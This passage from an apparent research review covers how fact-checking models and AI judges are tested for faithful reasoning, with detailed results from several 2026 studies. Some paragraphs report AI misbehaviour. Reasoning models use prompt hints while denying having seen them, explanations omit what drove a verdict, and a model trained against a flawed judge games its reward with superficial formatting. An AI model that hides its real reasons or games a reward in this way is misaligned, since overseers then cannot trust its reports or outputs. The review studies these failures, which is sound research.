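| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.59% | 44.58% | 12.70% | 38.55% |

All three models reached the expected verdict more often without the study than with it. This is a serious problem for the benchmark as a test of reading, because a model can score well on verdicts without seeing the study. A good score is therefore no evidence that the model used the study to reach its verdicts.

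The table doesn't establish that the study made the models worse, because the no-evidence condition had its own prompt, and a change of prompt alone can move GPT-5's result by about four times the gap shown. The task also differs. With the study, models given the detailed prompt must judge whether the claim represents the study accurately, rather than whether the claim is true.

The test has no true claims, so it can't distinguish a model that recalls the facts about hydroxychloroquine from one that labels every striking health claim false.

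Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 32 points, and most of the verdicts it newly got wrong had changed to "correct". The study, or the prompt that came with it, clearly pushed those verdicts in the wrong direction. These claims cite a real finding, and a model may well accept them if it reads the finding without noticing what is missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only slightly, from 78.97% to 76.19%, though the second figure comes from a single run.

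Other benchmarks differ in how much a model's memory can help. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared fact-checking articles written by six language models with professional articles on the same claims. The two were more similar for AVeriTeC claims than for a set of newer claims, which suggests the models had seen more of the AVeriTeC material in training. *ClaimDB* (2026), whose claims are about the contents of large databases, tested GPT-5 mini without access to the data and reported no evidence of such contamination.

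It is easiest to tell whether a model's verdict comes from memory or evidence when the two conflict. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, most of which now have successors, for repeated verdicts without evidence. They then gave each model evidence that contradicted its verdict, using accurate evidence if the model was wrong and evidence altered by GPT-4o if it was right.

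Qwen3-32B was right from memory on 87.72% of the claims, but on only 44.70% after it was given the altered evidence. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64.17% to 45.06%. Sun and colleagues count each change away from a true verdict as a failure. But in most of this literature a verdict is correct if it fits the evidence supplied, and in the test with Tim Roth this kind of change counts as a success. The two studies use conflicting standards, so no model can fully meet both.

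Whichever standard one prefers, neither source always determines the verdict. Qwen3-32B kept about half of its correct verdicts when given contrary evidence. When models were consistently wrong, accurate evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of their verdicts. The range was much wider for events after their training data ended. Among claims the models had consistently got wrong without evidence, Llama 3 8B accepted the evidence 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. However, all of those recent claims were true, so a model that accepts any evidence it is given would also do well on them.

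### Removing the evidence a verifier cites

Deng and colleagues removed the evidence that each model had itself chosen. The model gives a verdict and lists the sentences behind it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, then delete whatever the model cites next, for four rounds in all. They used only claims whose label is "supported" or "refuted". If the verdict depends on the evidence, the model should soon switch to "not enough information", and its accuracy against the original label should drop to zero. They express the first drop as a score called immediate sensitivity:

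*IS* = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀

Here *a*₀ is accuracy with all the evidence and *a*₁ is accuracy after the first deletion. Working back from the published scores gives these accuracies on FEVER, where low figures in the last two columns are better:

| Model | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
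| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on FEVER | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and taught to abstain | 96% | 1% | 0% |

These models all have newer successors, but the fourth row should still concern anyone who selects verifiers by accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most accurate verifier in the table, yet its verdicts hardly depend on the sentences it cites.

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence mainly to memory. In the fine-tuned model, the wording of the claims may explain just as much. RoBERTa reached 79% on two-way FEVER from the claims alone, not far short of 86%. Deng and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity during the deletions with their activity when judging from memory. On three of the four datasets, an untrained verifier's activity moved closer to the activity seen when judging from memory. But a model judging from memory still receives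 the claim, including any giveaway phrases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memory from that of wording. The fine-tuned model may also have kept its verdicts partly because its training contained no examples of abstaining.

A verdict may also stay the same after a deletion because sufficient evidence remains. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could. If a verifier cites the bridge's opening date, then cites the anniversary after the first sentence is deleted, its verdict is unchanged and both citations may be faithful. The repeated deletions are meant to address such cases. On SciFact, where abstracts often contain more than one sufficient sentence, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 83% to 31% after one deletion and to below 1% after four. The remaining evidence probably supported some of the correct verdicts after the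 first deletion. The 19% accuracy that remained on FEVER after four rounds is harder to explain this way.

If a model gives the same verdict after all the relevant evidence is removed, its original citation may still have been faithful. The model may use the opening date when it is in the evidence and rely on memory when it isn't. The deletion shows that the sentence wasn't necessary for the verdict, but not that the model ignored it.

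A changed verdict also does not show that the reason was good, because a verifier that bases "supported" on the year when building began will pass this test too.

The last row of the table comes from a model that the researchers trained on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, teaching it to abstain in the second case. They also had three language models find relevant sentences that the annotators had left unmarked. The new method was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER, a separate set of claims about climate change (75% versus 84%).

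The Climate-FEVER results also let us compare two tests of a rationale: whether it includes a sentence that people marked as evidence, and whether deleting it lowers accuracy. The model cited no marked sentence for 27% of its correct verdicts after ordinary fine-tuning, and for 8% with the full method. A version that learned from the extra sentences but not to abstain did nearly as well, at 12%, but deleting the sentences it cited lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth. Its verdicts depended on something other than those sentences, even though it had learned to cite evidence that people would mark.

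### Models that fill in verdict and justification together

Most language models write from left to right, so a verdict that comes first cannot depend on the justification after it. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. At each step it predicts every remaining blank from the prompt and the blanks already filled, then keeps only the prediction with the highest confidence.

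In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) used this property to study how verdicts and justifications affect each other, testing LLaDA-8B on claims from AVeriTeC's development set. The model received the reference evidence and chose between only two labels, so its results are not comparable with the AVeriTeC score. Each answer had 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 48 of them for the justification.

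LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps, even when prompted to give the justification first. Accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first. Devasier then prevented the model from filling in the verdict until it had filled in a set share of the other tokens. A 25% delay made no difference, probably because the first tokens were mostly formatting. A 50% delay reduced accuracy to 79.2%, and a 90% delay reduced it to 71.9%.

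The model's predictions for the blank verdict often favoured the correct answer early on, then reversed as the justification grew. Small errors in the justification became part of the text from which the model predicted the verdict, and eventually outweighed its better first assessment. Devasier calls this "refinement drift". The accuracies that the paper reports for each label imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so with the longest delay the model did hardly better than a program that always answers "refuted".

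Two further experiments tested the influence between verdict and justification, one direction at a time. In one, Devasier imposed the wrong verdict and had the model write the justification. An AI judge found that the model argued for the correct verdict instead in 44% of the justifications, defended the wrong one with faulty logic in 37%, and invented facts in 13%. The rest had other faults. One of the invented facts concerned a claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. Forced to refute the claim, the model wrote that she was confirmed on 26 September.

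In the other experiment, the model received these corrupted justifications and filled in only the verdict. Devasier blanked out words such as "true" and "refuted" so that the text would not reveal the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the model received the justifications people wrote for AVeriTeC.

The 40-point difference shows that a justification can strongly influence the verdict, but it doesn't measure the effect of bad reasoning alone. The human justifications were written to explain the correct verdict, so a model given one barely needs to weigh the evidence. Blanking out words also removed most of the signal from supporting justifications, while refuting ones kept telltale words such as "hoax". The model followed refuting justifications 85.6% of the time and supporting ones 26.6% of the time, and its accuracy on supported claims was 17.2%.

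In normal use, then, LLaDA's justification comes too late to be the source of its verdict, even though the model will follow a justification imposed on it. An experiment that imposes justifications could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the model's own justifications normally produce its verdicts. The study covers one modest-sized model with very short justifications, and longer reasoning may help on problems where each step depends on the one before.

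### Testing whether a written explanation is faithful

The reasons in a free-text explanation are harder to isolate than a cited sentence, which can simply be deleted. Many tests therefore change the input in a way that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions that change.

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints to prompts that pointed to a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the hint (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). In later work, some reasoning models used hints that they denied seeing.

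*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such tests establish, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since a hint might prompt a verifier to recheck the bridge's opening date and then base its verdict on that date. An explanation that cited only the date would be accurate but incomplete. It would be harder to defend if the verifier flatly denied having seen the hint.

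*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests that need no hint. The counterfactual test inserts a word into the input. Suppose the evidence now reads that the *rebuilt* bridge opened in May 1894, and the verdict changes from "supported" to "not enough information". If the new explanation doesn't mention the rebuilding, it fails, because it omits the word that changed the verdict. The input reconstruction test builds a new input from the explanation's reasons alone. If the model then gives a different answer, those reasons were not enough to produce the original one.

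The counterfactual test covers only cases where the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an unchanged label gives no relevant information about whether the explanation is faithful. Wordy explanations also pass the test easily, since an explanation that repeats the whole input will always contain the inserted word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) therefore compared explanations at five requested lengths, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. More accurate models scored higher for faithfulness. None of the datasets is about fact-checking, although one involves the similar task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

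Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists the usual methods, which include inserting a mistake, deleting steps and making the model answer before it has finished reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the altered steps probably didn't help produce it, but *FaithCoT-Bench* treats this only as a sign of potential unfaithfulness. The remaining steps may be enough to support the answer, as remaining evidence may be when some is removed.

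Nobody can check these tests against the truth, because the process that led to a prediction is usually unknown, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) note in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The tests can also disagree substantially with one another. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* when they ranked models' explanations by two recent measures of faithfulness.

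A verdict can also change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run should not count as definitive evidence, because a model's output varies. Ghafoor and colleagues gave GPT-5 each claim three times, with the same study and detailed prompt, and its verdict was the same in all three runs for only 73% of the claims. If a researcher had deleted a sentence between two of those runs, some verdicts would have changed even if the deletion had no effect. A sound test therefore needs repeated runs with and without the deletion.

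*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard. An observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation, and the explanation counts as faithful to the extent that it improves the predictions. If a verifier explains that the Aldmoor Bridge must have opened before 1900 because building began in 1887, the observer should expect it to accept the same claim about any bridge begun in that year, including one that opened in 1903. If the verifier does accept that claim, its explanation was faithful and also shows that it reached the correct verdict on the Aldmoor Bridge through faulty reasoning.

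## Tracing evidence through a system to its verdict

Most fact-checking systems retrieve a list of passages, narrow it to a shorter selection, get a model's reply based on that selection, and turn the reply into a final verdict. Researchers who save the output of each stage can often locate an error without altering the evidence and running the system again.

Suppose a system returns "not enough information" for the claim that the Aldmoor Bridge opened before 1900. The search may have missed the sentence that dates the opening to May 1894. The model may have received that sentence but not classified it as proof. Or the model may have returned "supported", and a later check replaced that label. All three faults produce the same wrong label, but a better search would fix only the first.

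### An audit of 293 claims

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* follows 293 claims through such a system: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to mislead verifiers, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The system works in four steps:

1. A search returns up to 40 passages.
2. The system selects at most eight of them, called the packet.
3. A model reads the claim and the packet. It returns a verdict, a stance for each passage and a written justification. The main experiments all use Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, an open model that already has a successor.
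4. Four validation rules check the reply. A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information".

One rule, stance alignment, is the consistency check on stances and confidence described earlier. The coverage rule accepts "supported" only if the model reports that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. The conflict rule requires a verdict of "conflicting evidence" when, and only when, there are passages on both sides. For claims with a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", the attribution review uses a second model call to check whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

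The researchers ran the system on two sizes of evidence store. The small stores hold only evidence that annotators had marked: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Search can hardly fail on the small stores, so any errors must come mostly from later steps. The full stores hold 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents.

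Reference evidence exists for 228 of the claims. (The other 65 are Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information".) In the small stores, a single search delivered a complete set of it to the model for 226 of the 228. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong:

| What happened to the reference evidence | Errors |
|---|---|
| The search did not find it | 0 |
| The search found it, but the packet left part of it out | 2 |
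| The system failed to return a valid result | 4 |
| The model had all of it, and the final verdict was wrong | 56 |

A developer who saw only the accuracy might have added more searches. The researchers tested four procedures that can search repeatedly, and these used two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain.

### Who decided that the evidence was insufficient

The most common error, made on 34 claims, was to answer "not enough information" when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". The model had the complete reference evidence for 33 of these claims. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and on the other 18 it gave a different verdict, which a validation rule overturned.

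Some of the 15 abstentions are easy to defend. One claim calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, and the evidence describes it as science fiction. The annotators counted this as a refutation, but a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model's stated reason for abstaining was that this didn't settle whether the event had happened. Another four cases required a further step, such as calculating a percentage from two stated counts. "Complete" evidence therefore means evidence that the annotators considered sufficient. These finer categories are tentative because another language model, Claude, proposed them and nobody checked them independently. The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

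Ten of the 18 overturned verdicts were correct. Another five were wrong in an odd way.

### Right reasoning with the wrong verdict

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that says the holiday honours those contributions. The model marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field.

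Stance alignment then changed the "supported" verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. The final answer was wrong, although the search had succeeded and the model had interpreted the retrieved text correctly.

This is the reverse of a right verdict for a wrong reason, and a score based on verdicts also hides it. The claim counts as one error, as it would if the model had misread the sentence or never seen it. Removing the rule would not help, because "supported" is wrong too. A developer who knew only the score might retrain the model to read better, when the fault was in how it filled in a form.

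The same thing happened with four other claims. In all five, the rule detected the contradiction but could only abstain, while taking the verdict from the model's stances would have given the reference label.

Larger models made the same mistake. The researchers gave ten models identical packets, and in 27 replies from eight of them, the verdict field contradicted the model's stance on every passage it had assessed with confidence. Those stances matched the reference label in 19 of the 27 replies. They didn't match it in the other eight, so some of those eight verdicts may have been correct by accident. The published counts don't show how many.

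### What the validation rules cost

Because the researchers saved each verdict before and after validation, they could measure the effect of the rules directly. In the small stores the rules changed 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict rule | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
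| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules cut the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a program that always answers "refuted" would get. They raised the number on FEVER from 80 to 81 and left it at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

Most of the damage came from the attribution review, which is triggered by words on a list. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The model correctly refuted it using a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the review, which withdrew the verdict. Another claim, about Nigeria, was that 35% of revenue "goes to states", and the review treated "states" as a verb of speech.

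Small differences in this study should be interpreted cautiously, because identical requests did not always get the same reply. When the researchers ran the system a second time on the small stores, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. This does not affect the drop from 71 to 65, since both numbers come from the same replies. But the effect varied across the ten models, which the researchers tested without the attribution review, from four correct verdicts gained to fifteen lost.

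The five verdicts that validation corrected are also worth checking, because the model's justifications may well support the wrong labels it originally chose. A reader who saw such a justification beside the corrected label would get the right verdict with the wrong reasons.

The researchers recommend measuring such a rule's error rate as one would for any other component. They don't conclude that systems should drop these rules, because a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader.

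### Correct verdicts without the reference evidence

With the full stores, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The audit classifies the errors, but its counts also provide information about the correct verdicts.

In the small stores, the system was right on 166 of the claims with reference evidence, and the model received all of that evidence each time. In the full stores, it was right on 137, but for at least 42 of those (31%) the model did not receive all the reference evidence. Most of the 42 are AVeriTeC claims. The model received every web page the annotators had cited for only six AVeriTeC claims, yet it gave correct verdicts on 36.

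A benchmark that required the reference evidence would reject all 42 verdicts. Some of them may rest on other pages that settle the claim just as well, and others on memory or a guess, but the trace doesn't show which. It also doesn't prove that the model used the reference evidence when it had it.

The small stores also partly explain the correct abstentions. The system was right on 49 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", but for 38 of those 49 the store held nothing about the subject, so there was little to mislead it. With all of Wikipedia to search, it was right on only 14 of the 65. Nearly all the new errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The researchers didn't check whether the passages justified those verdicts, so some of the errors could reflect wrong labels.

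### Certificates built from quotations

A system can also keep a record meant for people to inspect. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, which either issues a certificate for its verdict or abstains. They tested it on 300 AVeriTeC claims without search, using evidence packets that mixed the annotators' evidence with similar items written for other claims.

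A certificate requires the following:

1. Two model calls independently propose findings for or against the claim, each with quotations. One looks for the strongest case, the other for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
2. A program discards any quotation that does not appear word for word in the cited passage.
3. A third call, the auditor, reads the quotations without being told which side they are meant to help. It decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither.
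4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposal, the auditor confirms that the quotations cover the whole claim and match its scope, and no further rule blocks the inference.
5. The program works out the verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The researchers tried six ways of assigning models to these roles. Each produced between 149 and 168 certificates for the 300 claims, and between 77% and 81% of the certified verdicts were correct. This is only slightly better than asking a model once for a verdict. When Qwen 3.5 9B filled every role, 130 of its 166 certified verdicts were correct, compared with 121 when the same model was asked once about each of those claims.

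Over all 300 claims, the Tribunal did worse than the single call, with 164 correct verdicts against 186, because it abstained so often. It sometimes abstained because a safeguard blocked an inference. For the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version, both proposers quoted the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But a rule requires the claim to state the period of a numerical comparison. This claim stated none, so the rule discarded a correct reading, as a safeguard did in the Labor Day case. All six versions abstained, while three single models answered "refuted".

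Pavlíček and colleagues treat 77–81% as an upper limit on the share of certificates whose findings justify the verdict. A correct verdict may still rest on a bad finding, and no human assessed the findings. An earlier comparison by the group gives some reason to expect a lower figure, since certificates corrected three of a single model's wrong verdicts, but two of those corrections relied on reasoning that proved unsound when read.

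In a further experiment, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only items written for other claims. The 9B Tribunal still issued 38 certificates, 28 of them with the correct verdict. With a larger auditor of 27 billion parameters, it issued 25, 19 of them correct. About three quarters of the certified verdicts were right without any of the evidence collected for the claim. Some of the substitute items may have been relevant, since the researchers had chosen them for their similar wording, but others plainly were not.

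### The vegan claim

One claim in that experiment is "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". The packet contained an item from a different news story that had only the number 365 in common with the claim. The item's question was where a statement had appeared, and its answer was a prank website called React 365.

Both proposers in the 9B Tribunal quoted this item as evidence against the vegan claim. The 9B auditor agreed, on the grounds that the claim came from a prank website, and the program issued a certificate for "refuted". The quotation was genuine and every formal requirement was met, but the finding was about something else. In the 27B version, the auditor did not accept the same quotation, and the system abstained.

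The certificate's reason is certainly wrong, but its verdict is right only if AVeriTeC's reference label for the claim is "refuted". If the annotators chose "not enough information", the verdict is wrong too. Pavlíček and colleagues don't give the label, and professional fact-checks don't settle which it was. Full Fact's *It's unclear where these facts about veganism are from* reports that the British organisation had seen no evidence for the figure of 365 animals a year and that other estimates ran from 37 to 200, which could support either label. Full Fact rated the claim false for Facebook's fact-checking scheme because it had seen no evidence for any of the figures in the post. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists the same article as "not verifiable".

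### GauntletScore's ledger

Companies now advertise records of this kind. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a checker sold by Genstrata, the company they founded. It splits a claim into parts and asks "readers" (models from different providers) closed questions about each part. An evidence ledger stores every answer with its reader, source and strength. Fixed rules then combine the answers into a verdict, and an answer against the claim counts only if a second reader agrees. Hobbs and Hinson call the system auditable, meaning that one can trace each verdict to the stored answers and source passages that produced it.

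The advantage of such a ledger over a justification written after the fact is that the stored answers determine the verdict, because the program calculates it from them. This doesn't guarantee that a reader had a good reason for a particular answer. If a reader accepted the Aldmoor Bridge claim because of the building date, anyone could trace the correct verdict back to that answer, but recording the reason would not make it any better.

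Hobbs and Hinson tested the system on LLM-AggreFact, which scores only the final label, not the soundness of the record behind it. On 29,320 claims, the system's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, was 79.51%. The best published system had 79.45%, too close to show which is better. The test ran without retrieval because the benchmark supplies the documents, and it did not use the reports that customers receive, which show the passage the system relied on.

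The engine has several verdict levels, including "Confirmed", "Probably true" and "Leans true", but on the benchmark only "Confirmed" counts as supported. If the engine rates an unsupported claim "Probably true", it therefore gets full credit for a rejection, even though its stored answers lean towards accepting the claim. The engine also refused seven claims before any reader saw them, and these count as rejections too.

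Hobbs and Hinson used the ledger to trace errors to their source, as the audit of 293 claims did. For example, two readers settled 5,911 claims without a third, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. A rule that compares numbers caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. These counts show which stage decided a verdict and how often the label was right, but not whether the answers behind a correct label were true or whether the passages supported them. AI agents read the samples of errors, and no person checked their reading.

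To test the record itself, people would need to take a sample of correct verdicts and compare each stored answer with its passage. Pavlíček and colleagues propose a similar check for their certificates, in which independent readers also report how often they agree. Outsiders cannot check GauntletScore's benchmark run this way because the published file contains only an identifier and a label for each claim.

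## AI judges graded and trained on their reasons

Language models also check answers written by other models. An AI judge typically receives a user's request and two answers, writes its reasons and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to compare models and, when the judge serves as a reward model, to train them.

The verdict here is a choice between two answers, and it counts as correct if it matches the choice that people made. With only two options, the judge should often be correct by luck. It usually has no evidence text to quote, and its rationale consists of claims about the answers, for instance that one contains an error or ignores part of the request.

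### Matching reasons one to one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of people's reasons an AI judge also finds. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared two answers and explained their preference in free text. The 1,000 pairs of answers cover general conversation, code, science and several languages. The method works as follows:

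1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments into atomic reasons, each making one specific point about the answers. It drops vague remarks, repetitions and contradictions. The researchers keep only pairs with three to seven reasons, and the average is 4.4.
2. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, then chooses. In the evaluation every judge gives a list of the same length, such as five reasons.
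3. Another language model, Qwen3 Plus, scores from 0 to 1 how fully the judge's reasons express each human reason. A vague version of the same point scores 0.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several.

The result is called rationale consistency:

*RC* = (1/*N*) ∑ *Sₖ*/|*Hₖ*|

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *Hₖ* is the list of human reasons for pair *k*, and *Sₖ* is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows. The formula is a form of recall, so a judge's reason that matches no human reason doesn't lower the score directly, though it does take up a place on the judge's list.

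In one example, a user asks for ads for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". Answer A offers four ads with hashtags. Answer B offers three labelled options under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models that newer ones have since succeeded, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons differed:

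| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product. | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit ads. | missed | missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters. | missed | found |
| B leaves out playing in advance. | missed | found |
| **Score** | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading. It gave B credit for promising to stay under the limit without checking whether either answer did.

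The best of the 19 models in the study recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" only to mean spurious correctness, a right choice with wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals. They do not test for hidden goals.

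### Good reasons that score nothing

A judge can score low on rationale consistency and still reason soundly, because one decisive reason may be enough for a choice. On the ads, a judge that said only that answer A never names the product would have scored 1 of 4, although an ad that omits the product is hard to defend. The list also includes a fault in the preferred answer, B's failure to mention playing in advance. A judge earns credit for finding this fault even though it counts against choosing B.

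The human reasons can be debatable too. For example, the user didn't say whether the limit of 100 applied to characters or words, and A's first ad has 119 characters with hashtags and 95 without.

Some good reasons are lost when GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments. It was told to keep only points about problems, so a judge's correct praise for an answer's accuracy may have nothing to match. In one example, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair of answers, one of its objections was that an answer had switched to Geoffrey Howe and left out Douglas Hurd. A judge that gave only this objection would have scored 0 of 3, even though an annotator had made nearly the same point.

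The formula also averages over all pairs, whether the judge chose correctly or not, and measures how closely the judge's reasons align with human ones. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that 60% of correct choices are spurious. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that even a rationale that resembles the reference may rest on unsupported claims.

### Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3

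*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports spurious correctness, in which a judge makes the right choice for a bad reason. In the paper's example, a user froze during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and practical advice, and the other explains the role of the amygdala. A judge is spuriously correct if it prefers the comforting answer because it has bullet points.

Their grader compares each rationale with a reference rationale. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, checks whether the judge explicitly named them, and returns a pass or a fail. General statements, such as that one answer is more detailed, do not pass. These are the results for five of the models on HelpSteer3:

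| Model | Correct choices | Spurious correctness | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

The joint score is calculated from the other two columns. For RRM-32B, an open model built to act as a judge, it is 74.7% × (1 − 0.590), or 30.6%. In 1,000 comparisons, RRM-32B would choose correctly 747 times, with a passing rationale in 306 of those cases and a failing one in 441.

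The five models differ by only four points in accuracy, but RRM-32B's rate of spurious correctness is about ten times Gemini 3 Pro's. Lai and colleagues also report that models give better reasons when they think step by step before answering. The two versions of GPT-5 fit that pattern, but the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate of spurious correctness than the non-thinking version on all three of the study's benchmarks.

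Gemini 3 Pro's result, 5.6%, is the least trustworthy in the table, because the same model wrote the reference rationales and graded the answers. It may well give the same reasons when it judges a pair as when it writes the reference for that pair. For HelpSteer3, it merged human comments into a single explanation. The other two benchmarks have labels but no comments, so it wrote its own justification for the preferred answer. On one of them, PPE-Preference, its spurious correctness was only 1.6%, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5-thinking.

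Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed closely with human ones (F1 of 0.90) on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly. This supports the grading of Qwen3-14B, though the human graders used the same references as Gemini, which Gemini had written. The comparison can't show whether Gemini favoured its own rationales, because the sample contained none of them.

The rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, extracted the core arguments from the model's rationale and the human comments, and required an F1 above 0.5 between the two sets. On HelpSteer3, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices failed this test, more than twice the 12.4% that Lai and colleagues found for the same model. The rate was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. All of these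 models now have successors.

The same study ran a comparison on competition mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely, and correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice can have several valid reasons, but argue that the decisive ones must be fairly objective because the strongest models match the references so often. This is partly convincing. GPT-5-thinking could hardly match 88% of the time if the references were arbitrary, so alternative reasons probably do not explain most of RRM-32B's 59%. But strong models may also match the references because they share Gemini's habits.

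### Similar accuracy, different training results

A developer who uses a judge to train another model may care only about the judge's choices. To test whether accuracy is enough, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice, once with RRM-32B as the reward model and once with Qwen3-14B. The two judges were within a point of each other in accuracy on all three benchmarks.

For each prompt, the judge compared the trained model's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The reward was +1 if the judge preferred the trained model's answer and −1 if it did not. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and one with RRM-32B. The model trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on separate tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general ability, but the average score on those tests fell sharply for the model trained with RRM-32B.

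The trained model saw only the judge's +1 or −1, never its rationale, so bad reasons could do harm only by producing bad choices. For example, a judge that prefers bullet points will do well on a benchmark where the better answers happen to use them. But the model being trained can learn to put bullet points in every answer, and the judge will then reward answers that are no better. Lai and colleagues suggest that this kind of exploitation explains the collapse. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two judges also differ in size and in how their developers trained them.

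The researchers then compared several reward models. On HelpSteer3, the joint score correlated at 0.95 with the trained models' later performance, while accuracy correlated at only 0.37. Much of this gap comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without that model, the correlations recalculated from the published results for the other six are 0.90 for the joint score and 0.81 for accuracy. The joint score is still the better predictor, but with so few models the difference is too small to mean much.

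### Rewards that require a sound rationale

Lai and colleagues propose a reward of 1 for a correct choice whose rationale also passes, and 0 for everything else. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, graded the rationales during training because using Gemini 3 Pro so often would have cost too much.

Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for the choice by a score for the reasons, called average precision:

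*AP* = (1/|*H*|) ∑ *P*(*k*) · *m*(*k*)

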